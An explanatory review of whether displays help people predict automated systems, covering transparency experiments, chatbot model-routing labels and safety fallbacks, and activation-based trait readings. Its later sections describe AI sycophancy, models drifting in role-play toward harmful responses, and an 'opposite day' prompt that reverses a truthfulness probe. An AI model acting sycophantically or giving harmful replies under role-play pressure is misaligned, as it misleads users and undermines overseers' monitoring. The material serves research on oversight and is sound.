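So far the comparison has been with a user who knows only the overall refusal rate, but real users can also read the conversation. Suppose the cautious light comes on exactly when a message mentions the dose of a drug. A user who has noticed that the chatbot refuses half of such messages can already forecast a 50% chance of refusal for those and 10% for the rest, so her Brier score is 0.13 with or without the light.

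If the light came on because of something she couldn't see, such as a note stored from an earlier chat, and nothing in her messages hinted at it, she would get the full improvement of 0.03. What counts is whether the display changes the best available forecast for someone who already has the conversation. In symbols, where y is the system's next response, x is the visible conversation and d is the display, the display adds information only if

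$$P(y\mid x,d)\neq P(y\mid x)$$

for at least some conversations. A light that merely repeats what the text shows adds nothing in this sense. It may still help someone who reads carelessly or hasn't noticed the pattern, but a highlighted word in the message could do the same job.

A display may help users predict behaviour only when they combine it with the text. Imagine a chatbot that refuses medical questions and answers legal ones when a light is on, and does the opposite when it is off. If users ask equal numbers of medical and legal questions in each state, the chatbot refuses half of them whether the light is on or off. A researcher who compared only the two refusal rates would find no difference, but a user who knows the rule can always predict from the light and her question whether the chatbot will answer.

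The comparison group in an experiment has to see the same conversation as the group that sees the display. Otherwise, the researchers may credit the display with information that anyone could have read in the messages.

### Where the account stops fitting language models

The finite-state account suits the ordinary software around a language model, because engineers can list the software's states. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto describe the status of a complex system as a vector of the active modes in all its components. If a product offers three models and has web search, memory and a safety flag that can each be on or off, the vector has 24 possible values. An engineer could check a display against all 24, and against the changes between them, including those the user never commanded.

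A list of this kind isn't feasible for the model itself. Its response depends on the whole text so far, and a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces would allow 10⁵⁰ sequences of just ten pieces. Engineers would have to group sequences that lead to similar behaviour into a manageable number of states, but they have no written rules for the model's behaviour as they do for a gearbox's. They have to estimate it by trying many inputs, and the estimate may not hold for inputs they didn't try.

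A chatbot's events and outcomes are also hard to define. A push on a lever is the same event every time, but a user can ask the same medical question in many ways, and a small change of wording may turn an answer into a refusal. The gearbox ends up in one of three speeds, whereas users can disagree about whether a chatbot's softened answer counts as a refusal. Heymann and Degani left systems that mix continuous and discrete events to future research.

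Almost any display of a language model's state will fail the strict condition, because two conversations with the same label will nearly always differ in some probability that matters to someone. The cautious light would fail it too if, while it was on, the chatbot refused 70% of messages about drugs and 30% of other messages. The light would still be worth showing if it helped users make better forecasts than they could from their own messages alone.

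## Does showing plans and intentions help more than showing the current state?

A pilot has to work out where a climb will end if the autopilot's display shows only vertical speed, but can read the answer if it also shows the altitude at which the aircraft will level off. Researchers have tested displays that also show a machine's plans in cockpits, control rooms, military robots and self-driving cars. People mostly did somewhat better with them, but few of the experiments measured whether people predicted the machine's behaviour better.

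### Three levels of awareness

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is going on around them. In 1988 Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen in the near future. A driver might see brake lights ahead, realise that traffic is backing up from an exit, and expect the car in front to stop.

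Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, matched these levels with three kinds of information that a robot or software agent can show its operator. For a robot that carries supplies, they might look like this:

| Level | What the operator does | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perceives | Current state, goals and proposed actions | Going to the rally point by the north road |
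| 2 | Comprehends | Reasoning and constraints | The south road is exposed to fire |
| 3 | Projects | Expected outcomes, chance of success, uncertainty | Will arrive in 20 to 30 minutes with a third of its battery left |

Although Endsley's levels build on each other, a display can show one kind of information without the others. An operator in a hurry may need only the robot's proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasons for the action.

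Level 1 of the model includes plans and intentions as well as the current state. An experiment that compares level 1 with level 3 therefore usually compares a display that already includes the machine's goal with one that adds the reasons for the goal and the expected result, rather than comparing the current state with plans.

### Adding the levels one at a time

The US Army Research Laboratory tried the model on a simulated robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) split 45 college students into three groups and asked them questions about the robot as its icon moved across a map. The first group saw only the robot's current status. The second also saw which areas would help or hinder it, and the third saw all of this plus its projected status, with the uncertainty. Neither awareness nor workload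 differed significantly between the groups. With about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, did find a benefit. Their design was more sensitive because each of the 60 participants used every display. Participants kept track of the robot while looking out for threats in a virtual environment. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes the four displays. The first showed information such as the robot's location, resources and current goal. The second added the main motive for its actions, such as saving time. The third added predictions, such as its arrival time and resource use, and the fourth added uncertainty.

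Participants predicted the robot's future state better with the third display than with the first or second. The fourth display did not improve predictions further, and workload was about the same with all four. The third display also improved participants' understanding of why the robot acted as it did, though the choice of display accounted for only about 6% of the variation in understanding scores.

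This is the most direct evidence in the squad-robot research that showing projections helps people predict. But the third display included forecasts of the robot's arrival time and resource use, so participants could answer any question about these by remembering a number. Such forecasts are still useful, but recalling them doesn't show that participants could have predicted something the display left out, such as what the robot would do if its path were blocked. Boyce and colleagues partly addressed this by separating the questions that every group could answer from those that needed the extra information, and they found no significant difference on either set.

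Other experiments tested whether people make better decisions when they see more of an agent's plan. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had participants direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second. Its recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information such as the commander's intent. Participants made the best decisions when the display showed the basic plan, the reasoning and the projected outcome with its uncertainty. They took no longer and reported no more workload. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with uncertainty added as a separate step. Participants again did best with the fullest display, but they took longer to respond.

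The agent gave these participants its plan, so they had to judge how the plan would turn out and whether it suited the mission, not predict what the agent would do. Someone can judge plans well without being able to say which one the agent will recommend next. The two experiments are therefore good evidence that projections help people decide whether to accept a proposal, but weak evidence that they help people predict what the system will do.

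More information can also make decisions worse. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe two experiments in which participants guided a convoy with help from RoboLeader, an agent that recommended route changes. Some participants received only the recommendation, some also received a reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", and some received the reason and the age of the information, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour".

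In the first experiment, participants knew little about the alternative route. Those who saw the reason chose better routes and were less likely to go along with RoboLeader uncritically. Adding "1 hour" eliminated these improvements, perhaps because participants didn't know how to interpret it. Participants also reported more trust in RoboLeader in the two conditions where they chose worse routes.

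In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the reasons seemed to harm people who had described themselves as prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else. A reason is much less useful to someone who can already compare the routes than to someone who knows little about them.

### What a review of 17 experiments found

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched for experiments that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. From 1,575 papers they kept 17, of which about half concerned military tasks. They found a general trend in favour of transparency, but the results depended on what the operator had to do.

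The results were most consistent in six experiments where people responded to an agent's proposals. In three of these, people accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones when they saw more information, and only one found no such effect. None found a change in workload. People responded faster in two experiments and more slowly in one.

In five experiments, people supervised a machine and took over when necessary, and transparency also helped in most of them. In one group of studies, people supervising unmanned aircraft had better awareness when the display showed an aircraft's past, present or projected flight path. People only watched in the other six experiments, and the results were unclear. In one of these, the extra information didn't improve the awareness of passengers in a self-driving car.

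Two of the supervision studies are exceptions. In the first, people guided a simple robot around a track. In one condition, the robot explained its moves in messages such as "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left", and in another it added that it was turning to avoid a collision. Adding this reason did not improve people's awareness, presumably because they could already guess why a robot would turn away from an obstacle. Workload rose with transparency, which the study attributed to the extra reading.

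Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear plant operators. In the first two, they put information about the automation next to the components it controlled and added spoken messages. Operators responded faster and reported less workload. In the third, an automated agent started up the whole plant from cold, and separate displays showed its current step, what it had done and which actions it would take next. Operators with these displays were no more aware of the situation, and they noticed fewer problems in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to watch both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. The third experiment showed the most explicit plan, so showing a plan doesn't help if people have to neglect something more important to read it.

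Few of the 17 experiments tested prediction separately. Nine measured situation awareness, which includes predicting what will happen next, but a single awareness score can rise just because people know more about the present. One study found a benefit when it tested participants' knowledge, but not when participants rated their own awareness. The reviewers suspect that the ratings reflect confidence more than awareness.

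All 17 experiments added information cumulatively, so they cannot show whether a projection helps on its own or only when added to the plan and the reasons for it. Twelve used participants with no expertise in the task, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Van de Merwe and three colleagues later studied experts in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, in which 34 ships' navigators interpreted information from a system that steers ships away from collisions and shallow water. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on awareness and task performance in this setting, but none on workload.

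### A cockpit label that describes behaviour

Ordinary cockpit annunciators name the active mode, but many pilots who could name a mode didn't know what it would do. In *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998) designed an annunciator for the MD-11 airliner that described the guidance in terms of the aircraft's behaviour and targets. They tested it with airline pilots who flew a complete flight in a simulator. Pilots trained specifically in the logic of vertical guidance performed better than a group without that training, and those who had both the training and the new annunciator improved most.

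The experiment can't show whether the new labels would help untrained pilots, because no group had the annunciator without the training. It does show that the labels helped even pilots who had just studied the system. The researchers also recorded pilots' errors about the next annunciation, which is close to a forward simulation test, but they summarise the benefit as better performance in general.

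The new annunciator may have worked because it used words that pilots could apply directly, but it may also have distinguished conditions that the old label grouped together. A label such as "vertical navigation" covers climbing, levelling off and descending, so a label for each behaviour gives the pilot more information as well as clearer information. An experiment would need to keep the number of distinct labels constant to measure how much the wording contributed.

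A display of targets might also help pilots notice when they have given the automation the wrong instructions. Feary and colleagues cite an analysis of 184 incident reports in which 46% involved mistakes in entering the flight plan, compared with 20% in which pilots failed to detect or anticipate a mode change. (Some reports involved several problems.) If a pilot types in the wrong waypoint, the mode label will still be correct, so it won't reveal the mistake. A display of where the aircraft is heading might, because the pilot can compare it with where she wants to go.

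### What pedestrians need to know

A pedestrian who wants to cross in front of a self-driving car mainly needs to know whether it will stop, and a sign showing that it is driving itself doesn't tell them. *External HMI for self-driving vehicles* (Faas, Mathis and Baumann, 2020) compared several kinds of information that such a car could display to people outside. Showing the car's driving status helped to explain why nobody was at the wheel. Pedestrians saw it as a gimmick when the display also showed what the car had perceived, but showing what the car intended to do brought further improvements.

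The difference makes sense because a car that has detected a pedestrian may still drive on. Showing the car's distance or arrival time can make its intention even clearer. *Distance-based eHMIs for the Interaction between Automated Vehicles and Pedestrians* (2020) found that displays with this information were easier to use than displays without it. But ease of use doesn't measure how well pedestrians predict what the car will do, and they can also tell a good deal from whether it is slowing down.

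Displays of intent can be as hard to understand as mode labels. *Interpreting externally expressed intentions of an autonomous vehicle* describes a survey in Estonia in which people watched animations of signals a car might use. The results suggested that people may not understand the car's intention if they don't already know the signals. For instance, a green light on the front of a car could mean that the pedestrian may go or that the car is about to go.

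### Does a chatbot have a plan to show?

An autopilot steers by a target altitude stored in its software, and its display can show that same number. A language model produces its reply one piece of text at a time and may have no equivalent record of where the reply is going. If a chatbot first writes "I'll compare the two treatments and then recommend one", it has generated that sentence the same way as the rest of the reply, and nothing forces the recommendation to follow. A written plan may still predict what comes next well, but researchers have to test this, as they do with a model's written reasoning.

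The ordinary software around the model is more like an autopilot, because it can hold a queue of actions that the chatbot will take once the user approves them, and a company could show that queue accurately in advance. If the chatbot is about to send an email or delete some files, a user who sees the recipient or the list of files can stop it in time. She is in a similar position to the people who accepted or rejected an agent's proposals, so the most consistent results in van de Merwe and colleagues' review probably apply to her. Those results suggest that she would approve more of the right actions and fewer of the wrong ones, but not that she would get better at guessing which action the chatbot will propose.

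A company could also forecast a chatbot's behaviour without finding any plan inside it. Suppose a user has typed a question but hasn't sent it. The software could run the question through the model 20 times in the background and, if the model refused 14 times, show a 70% chance of refusal. With only 20 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%, but that is still much better than knowing nothing. This would be a level 3 display without level 1 or level 2, a combination that none of the 17 experiments tested.

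A forecast of a chatbot's reply would often be pointless, because the user could send the message and see the actual reply within seconds. Pilots and robot operators need forecasts because by the time they see what the machine does, they may be unable to undo it. For a chatbot, a forecast is most useful before a task that takes an hour, uses up a paid allowance or changes something outside the conversation.

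In one respect, the robot experiments may apply better to chatbots than to the military setting they were intended for. Their use of college students instead of soldiers is a fair criticism, but chatbot users aren't experts either, and most have had no training. Unlike the participants, chatbot users have usually read the whole conversation and written half of it. A chatbot's statement that it intends to answer a question about tax would therefore be as redundant as the robot's explanation that it was turning to avoid a collision.

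In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley considers displays of the present and near future best for situation awareness. She says explanations mostly cover past events and help people build a general picture of how a system works. A chatbot user can benefit from both. A notice that the next step will delete the user's files helps immediately, while an explanation of why the last request failed may help the user predict what will happen to a similar one next week.

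## Does telling users which model or mode is answering help them?

The software around a language model can switch to a different model mid-conversation without changing the chat window. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was a group of models, some weaker and cheaper than others, but Fortune (2025) reported that many ChatGPT users assumed it was a single model. A label that names the model can correct that assumption. It helps users predict the next reply only if they know something about the named model and that model also answers their next message.

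### How ChatGPT picks a model

OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes ChatGPT's router, a program that sent each message to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons for longer. The choice depended on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the two models took over.

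OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) promoted the router as a convenience because users no longer had to choose the "right" model. But OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as which answers people preferred and when they switched models by hand. So a user who had worked out in August which questions went to the slower model could be wrong a few months later, even if they had read every announcement.

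ChatGPT didn't always show users which model had answered. In the GPT-5.5 version, users who selected Thinking manually always saw a trace of the model's reasoning, but those switched automatically from Instant to Thinking might see no trace if the reasoning was brief, according to OpenAI. A user who saw no trace therefore couldn't conclude that Instant had answered. In company accounts, an administrator could also redirect reasoning requests from "Auto" to a smaller model, OpenAI explains, so two people with the same setting on their screens could get different models.

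OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers on 14 September 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. These subscribers can now predict more from the label "Instant", because it normally stays accurate until they change the setting. However, asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no longer changes its thinking level for them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, and no on-screen label indicates this to those who learnt the trick in 2025.

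### Sensitive conversations and safety checks

In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected" (quoted in Reece, 2025). The model menu would then show the model the user chose, not the one that answered. The Decoder reported that users received no notice of the switch and could discover it only by asking.

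Asking the system which model it is may not tell users which model wrote the previous reply. OpenAI was switching models for one message at a time, and the question "which model are you?" is a new message. If the question isn't sensitive, the default model may answer it and correctly give its own name, even if a different model wrote the previous reply.

Within weeks, OpenAI changed where it sent sensitive messages. By October, they went to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected Auto or a model that doesn't reason at length, because GPT-5 Instant could respond more quickly, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). ChatGPT could still switch models for safety in September 2026, but OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement what would trigger a switch, which model would take over or whether the user would see a notice.

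Earlier conversations can also affect how ChatGPT responds. OpenAI describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Such a note may lead ChatGPT to respond more cautiously to a message that looks harmless by itself. The model's name would be the same either way, so users could not tell from it whether a note was in place.

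OpenAI gives users more warning about requests involving cybersecurity or biology. It may tell them that the request needs extra safety checks and offer to retry it on a faster model that may be less capable. This is more useful than a label on the finished reply because the user can decide whether to wait. But OpenAI notes that the message can also depend on recent account activity, so rewording the request may not prevent it.

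Notices about model switching sometimes appeared only after the switching had begun. When OpenAI was rerouting flagged requests in Codex, its coding tool, only a test version showed a message about it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* said that all versions would do so within days. The checks applied to whole accounts at the time, although OpenAI planned to check individual requests in most cases. A programmer whose account was affected could therefore get a different model for an ordinary request, and nothing in the request's wording would explain why.

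### Where Anthropic sends a flagged request

Anthropic labels its fallbacks, and users who read the company's two help pages on switching can also work out in advance where a flagged request is likely to go. The destination depends on the subject and on the model they have selected:

| Flagged request | Fable 5.1 selected | Opus 5.5 selected | Opus 5 selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology with dual uses | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
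| Writing code that exploits a security flaw | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Specialised chip software for building frontier language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Extracting the model's hidden reasoning | An Opus model | Blocked | Blocked |

A user who has read the help pages and sees the label "Opus 5" can infer that another virology question won't cause a switch, although Opus 5 may still refuse it. She can also infer that a request for code to break into a computer may move her down again, to Opus 4.8. She couldn't infer either from the name alone. The models that requests fall back to also change. When Anthropic introduced automatic fallback for developers, Opus 4.8 was the only option.

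The label also doesn't show what triggered the check. "Fable 5.1" looks the same whether or not an attached file is about to cause another switch, so the label fails the adequacy condition. Anthropic is refining its checks on Opus by using "account trust signals", which the label doesn't show either.

Developers who use Anthropic's models through their own software get more help than people who use the chat window. Anthropic says that when a check blocks a developer's request, the response includes the category of check, but the company describes the chat notice only as explaining that the model switched. Adding the word "biology" to that notice would help a user whose message mentioned both a virus and a computer network, because she would know which part to change.

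A wrong guess about how the system will respond can cost a user money. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including those stopped by its biology checks. Warning users before they send such a request would help them avoid the charge, but it would also help attackers avoid it.

### When the name stays and the model changes

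On 6 August 2026 OpenAI updated the GPT-5.6 Sol model in ChatGPT to give shorter, more focused answers and to correct users when agreeing wouldn't help them. It announced the change in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) but kept the model's name. It didn't update the version in Codex and in Work, the part of ChatGPT meant for longer tasks, so the same name then referred to two versions that behaved differently. A user who had learnt in July how GPT-5.6 Sol responded to a weak argument could no longer rely on that in August, unless she was using Codex or Work.

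One name can also cover several models by design. Since October, paying subscribers have been able to select "GPT-6" in ChatGPT's menu. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Sol answers at every thinking level except Pro, where GPT-6 Astra answers. Users therefore need to check both the menu and the thinking slider to work out which model is answering. If a subscriber on the 200-dollar Pro plan uses up the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT switches to GPT-5.6 at the Medium level. For other thinking limits, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT may continue with "another available model".

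Of the triggers for switching models, usage limits are the easiest to display, because the software already counts the messages. A line such as "three messages left, then GPT-5.6" would let a user save the stronger model for her hardest question. OpenAI shows when an allowance will reset, if that information is available, but the user also needs to know when she will lose access to the stronger model.

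### The evidence that labels help

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their labels and notices in some detail, but neither cites a controlled test of whether these help people predict what the chatbot will do. The case for routing labels therefore rests on experiments with other systems and on arguments about how people could use the name of a model or mode.

Karsenty and Botherel (2005), in *Transparency strategies to help users handle system errors*, studied a telephone dialogue system that gave plane and train times. It sometimes rejected or misunderstood what callers said. The researchers tested ways of making the system more "visible" when callers didn't know enough about it to get what they wanted. They adapted the information to the caller's needs, since experts and beginners lack different information. They ran the test as a partial Wizard of Oz simulation, in which a hidden person does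 some of the machine's work.

They assessed whether callers responded appropriately after an error. A user who has just seen a notice that the model switched is in a similar position, since she has to decide whether to reword her message or carry on. But a caller can recover well from an error she didn't foresee, so even a large benefit in this test would not show that callers had become better at predicting the system. A timetable service also has a much narrower job than a chatbot, so there are fewer things to explain when it fails.

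In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when a program changes after people have got used to it. Participants repeatedly decided whether to accept the program's recommendation, and learnt from experience when it tended to be wrong. The researchers found that an update could make the program more accurate but still make the person and program perform worse together, because the new version made mistakes where the person had learnt to trust it.

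Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, 20 of them about tax. It gets every tax question wrong and the rest right. A user who has noticed this looks up the tax answers herself and ends up with 100 correct answers. After an update, the assistant gets every tax question right but makes ten mistakes elsewhere. Its accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, but if she still checks only the tax answers, she ends up with ten wrong answers instead of none.

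Bansal and colleagues measured this problem with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example, the old version got 80 answers right and the new one still gets 70 of those right, so the score is 87.5%. When the researchers retrained programs for three high-stakes prediction tasks in the usual way, the updates were not compatible. Penalising new mistakes during training improved compatibility.

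The user in this example could tell from a new version number that her rule about tax might no longer work, but not where the new mistakes were. She couldn't learn that from a better average score either. In OpenAI's internal tests on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with the updated GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. But users who had learnt which of the older model's answers to check would also need to know whether the remaining errors were in the same places.

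### A name is worth what the user knows about it

The main argument for labels is that they let people keep separate expectations for separate models. Suppose a programmer gets 100 answers from a strong model, five of them wrong, and 100 from a weaker one, 25 of them wrong. She has time to check only 100 of the 200 answers. Without labels she has to choose at random, and will catch about 15 of the 30 mistakes. With labels she can check everything from the weaker model and catch 25. The label is useful here even if it arrives only with the reply, because she is deciding whether to trust an answer she already has.

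Labels also help users attribute what they see to the right model. If a product secretly replaces a strong model with a weaker one, users will blame the strong model for the weaker one's mistakes and carry that impression into later conversations. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that researchers raised a similar objection to the hidden safeguards in Fable 5, because degraded answers could distort their evaluations of the model. Their objection is a good reason to label every switch, even if the labels never help users predict the next one.

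But the programmer could use the labels only because she knew that one model was weaker. Most users have little experience of a fallback model, since they use it only when something has gone wrong. If it gets a quarter of a user's questions wrong, there is a 24% chance that its first five answers will all be right. The user might then trust it as much as the strong model, and the label would not change which answers they checked.

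Some fallback models are especially hard for users to learn to predict. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant Mini for users who have used up their allowance of GPT-5.3 Instant. Because it is only a fallback, it doesn't appear in the model menu, according to OpenAI's announcement as reposted in Devicebase's *GPT-5.3 Instant mini in ChatGPT* (2026). Users therefore can't select it to try a few questions before they have to depend on it.

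Companies can avoid this problem by describing the behaviour instead of naming the model, as the designers of the MD-11's experimental annunciator did. OpenAI took a step in this direction when, as The Decoder reported, it replaced the individual model names at the top of ChatGPT's menu with "Instant", "Thinking" and "Pro". Someone who has never used ChatGPT can guess that "Instant" will be quick, but not how often it will be wrong. The same menu also offered a version called "Latest", a label that stays accurate however much the model behind it changes.

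Mode labels can be more informative than model names when the software enforces what they describe. Some coding agents, for example, have a "plan" mode in which the agent proposes changes without making them. If the software blocks changes in that mode, a beginner with no experience of the model can predict from the label that her files won't be changed. "Auto" is much less helpful. In ChatGPT it meant that the software could move a question from Instant to Thinking, so users couldn't tell from the label which of them would answer.

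A good test of routing labels would give everyone the same conversation with the same switches between models. One group would see no label, a second would see the model's name, and a third would see the name with a sentence about how that model usually behaves. Before each message, participants would estimate the chance that a different model would answer and the chance that the reply would be complete. If only the third group made better forecasts, companies would know that adding a description to their labels matters more than making the name more prominent.

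## How much do a language model's activations reveal about its next reply?

Software can take a reading from a model's activations before the model starts writing its reply. The reading can change with every message, whereas a label such as "GPT-6" stays the same even if the model grows more flattering over a conversation. The reading can help users only if it carries information about the coming reply. Researchers have mostly checked such readings against the instructions they gave the model, and less often against what the model then wrote.

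### Making a trait vector

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of activations for it. A trait vector is a list of the same length that points from the model's typical activations when it lacks a trait towards those when it shows the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) credits a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, with formalising the idea under the name "persona vectors".

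In their 2026 study, Karny and colleagues made a vector for empathy as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in a pair asked for "compassion and genuine care", and the other told the model to dismiss the person's emotional state as irrelevant.
2. Claude also wrote 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has just lost their job. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answered each question under all ten prompts, which produced 400 replies.
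3. A third model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored every reply for empathy from 0 to 100. The researchers threw out refusals and any reply that didn't match its prompt.
4. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each remaining reply, then averaged the results separately for the empathetic and the unempathetic replies.
5. They subtracted the unempathetic average from the empathetic one.

The method needs examples of both kinds, and a model may refuse to supply one of them. Zeng and colleagues could not make a vector for "evil" from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b because the model would not produce evil replies, so they used one from a retrained version of the model. Karny and colleagues also had too few examples of toxicity and sycophancy because of refusals, and their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, misjudged some of the replies they did get. They generated five times as many replies and switched to a stronger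 judge. These traits are among the hardest to measure, and they are probably the ones users would most like to be warned about.

### From vector to score

The trait score measures how far the model's current activations extend along the trait vector:

$$s=\frac{a\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

Here *v* is the trait vector and *a* is the list of activations at the last token of the user's message. The numerator is their dot product, found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. The denominator is the squared length of *v*, which is the sum of the squares of its numbers.

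Suppose a layer produced only two numbers per token. If its activations averaged (5, 3) for empathetic replies and (1, 1) for unempathetic ones, the trait vector would be the difference, (4, 2), with a squared length of 16 + 4 = 20. A message that leaves the activations at (1, 3) would then score (1×4 + 3×2)/20, or 0.5.

This formula always puts the two group averages exactly 1 apart, at 1.3 and 0.3 in the example, but it doesn't necessarily put zero halfway between them. A typical unempathetic reply in the example has a positive score, so the sunburst display would label it "empathetic", as it does every positive score. Real activations may be less lopsided than these invented ones, but a user who checks which side of the chart is lit up is relying on zero being in the right place.

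Karny and colleagues rescaled the scores before showing them. They simulated conversations under extreme system prompts, then divided positive scores by the highest simulated score and negative scores by the lowest. A full wedge therefore means that the score is at least as extreme as any in those simulations, not that every reply will be empathetic.

### Why researchers read the score before the reply

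The model processes text from left to right, so the activations at the last token of the user's message can reflect the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the new message. The model produces the first token of its reply from this point. Karny and colleagues chose the last token for this reason, and because the display can then update before the reply appears. Averaging activations over the whole conversation would have weighted its parts differently than the model does.

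The score is the same for every reply that the model might produce from that point, so at best it forecasts a tendency.

The network computes its activations from the words it has received, so anyone who could read all of those words and work out how the network responds to them would learn nothing more from a trait score based on the activations. No user can work that out, and many can't see the system prompt. The score could therefore help by reflecting instructions the user can't see and by summarising how the network responds to the words the user can see.

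### Linear probes

A linear probe is another way to read a trait from activations. Instead of subtracting averages, researchers collect labelled examples and train a simple classifier to tell them apart. The usual kind, logistic regression, estimates the probability of the trait as

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}}$$

Training sets the probe's weights *w*, which correspond to the trait vector, and the number *b*, which determines where the probe's output changes from "no" to "yes". The trait score has no equivalent of *b*.

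*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses probes to find which parts of a model hold information about sycophancy. If a probe on one part is accurate, that part contains information that predicts the behaviour, though the model may not use that information. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny and colleagues used differences between averages instead of probes, because probes need more data and a training step. They acknowledged that a more complex method might have captured the traits more faithfully.

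### How well readings forecast behaviour

Adding trait vectors to a model's activations changes what it writes. When Zeng and colleagues did this to two open models during writing, hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy increased most. But these were large changes to the activations, and they do not show that the small differences that arise in ordinary use predict behaviour. Some traits also vary too little to be worth displaying. Both models already scored high on all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, and adding the vectors barely changed those scores.

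Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a forecast in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and subtracted each model's average activations in these roles from its average when responding in its usual helpful manner. The difference, called the Assistant Axis, measures how close a model is to its usual behaviour.

They then started 2,750 conversations in which a model played a character and answered a harmless question. They followed each opening with 440 harmful requests, one at a time, and counted how often the model gave a harmful response. The reading from the first reply had a correlation of between 0.39 and 0.52 with that rate, so it accounted for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation. The correlation may well be weaker in everyday use, because ordinary conversations vary less than these, in which the characters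 ranged from angels to demons.

The reading predicted harmless responses better than harmful ones. Models near the Assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful responses, while those far from it sometimes did, depending on the character they played. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from that end, but the demon gave more harmful responses. Anyone could have guessed this from the system prompt, so the reading would work best alongside the text.

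Lu and colleagues also followed the readings through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual manner when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the simulated user disclosed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. A numerical summary of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. A computer, at least, could therefore recover much of the reading from the words the user had just typed.

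The same summary predicted only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on where it was before. A gauge reading may therefore be out of date as soon as the user changes the subject. The study's readings were also averages over the words of each reply, so they described replies the model had already written. A display that updates before the reply would be based on less information.

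### When the same reading changes its meaning

A reading that is accurate at the start of a conversation can be wrong by the end. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate true from false answers to questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. After they told Gemma 3, an open Google model, that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers, the probe rated false answers as more factual than true ones.

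The researchers retrained the probe with opposite-day examples to fix this, but it failed again in longer conversations. In one, they replayed a script in which a chatbot described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. The probe still worked on basic science questions, but its readings reversed for questions about chakras. Gemma's own answers to the chakra questions fell from 78% correct to 0%.

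So the reading followed the model's answers rather than the truth. It might still have predicted Gemma's next reply fairly well, but a user who took "factual" to mean "true" would have been misled just when Gemma had started to make false claims. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, most involving role-play, and found much smaller changes after stories that were clearly fiction.

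One trait name can also cover several behaviours that a model represents differently. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguished factual sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user pushes back, from opinion sycophancy, where it drops a neutral position and adopts the user's view. They trained a probe on each kind and tested it on both. The results are given as AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

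| Probe trained on | Tested on | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
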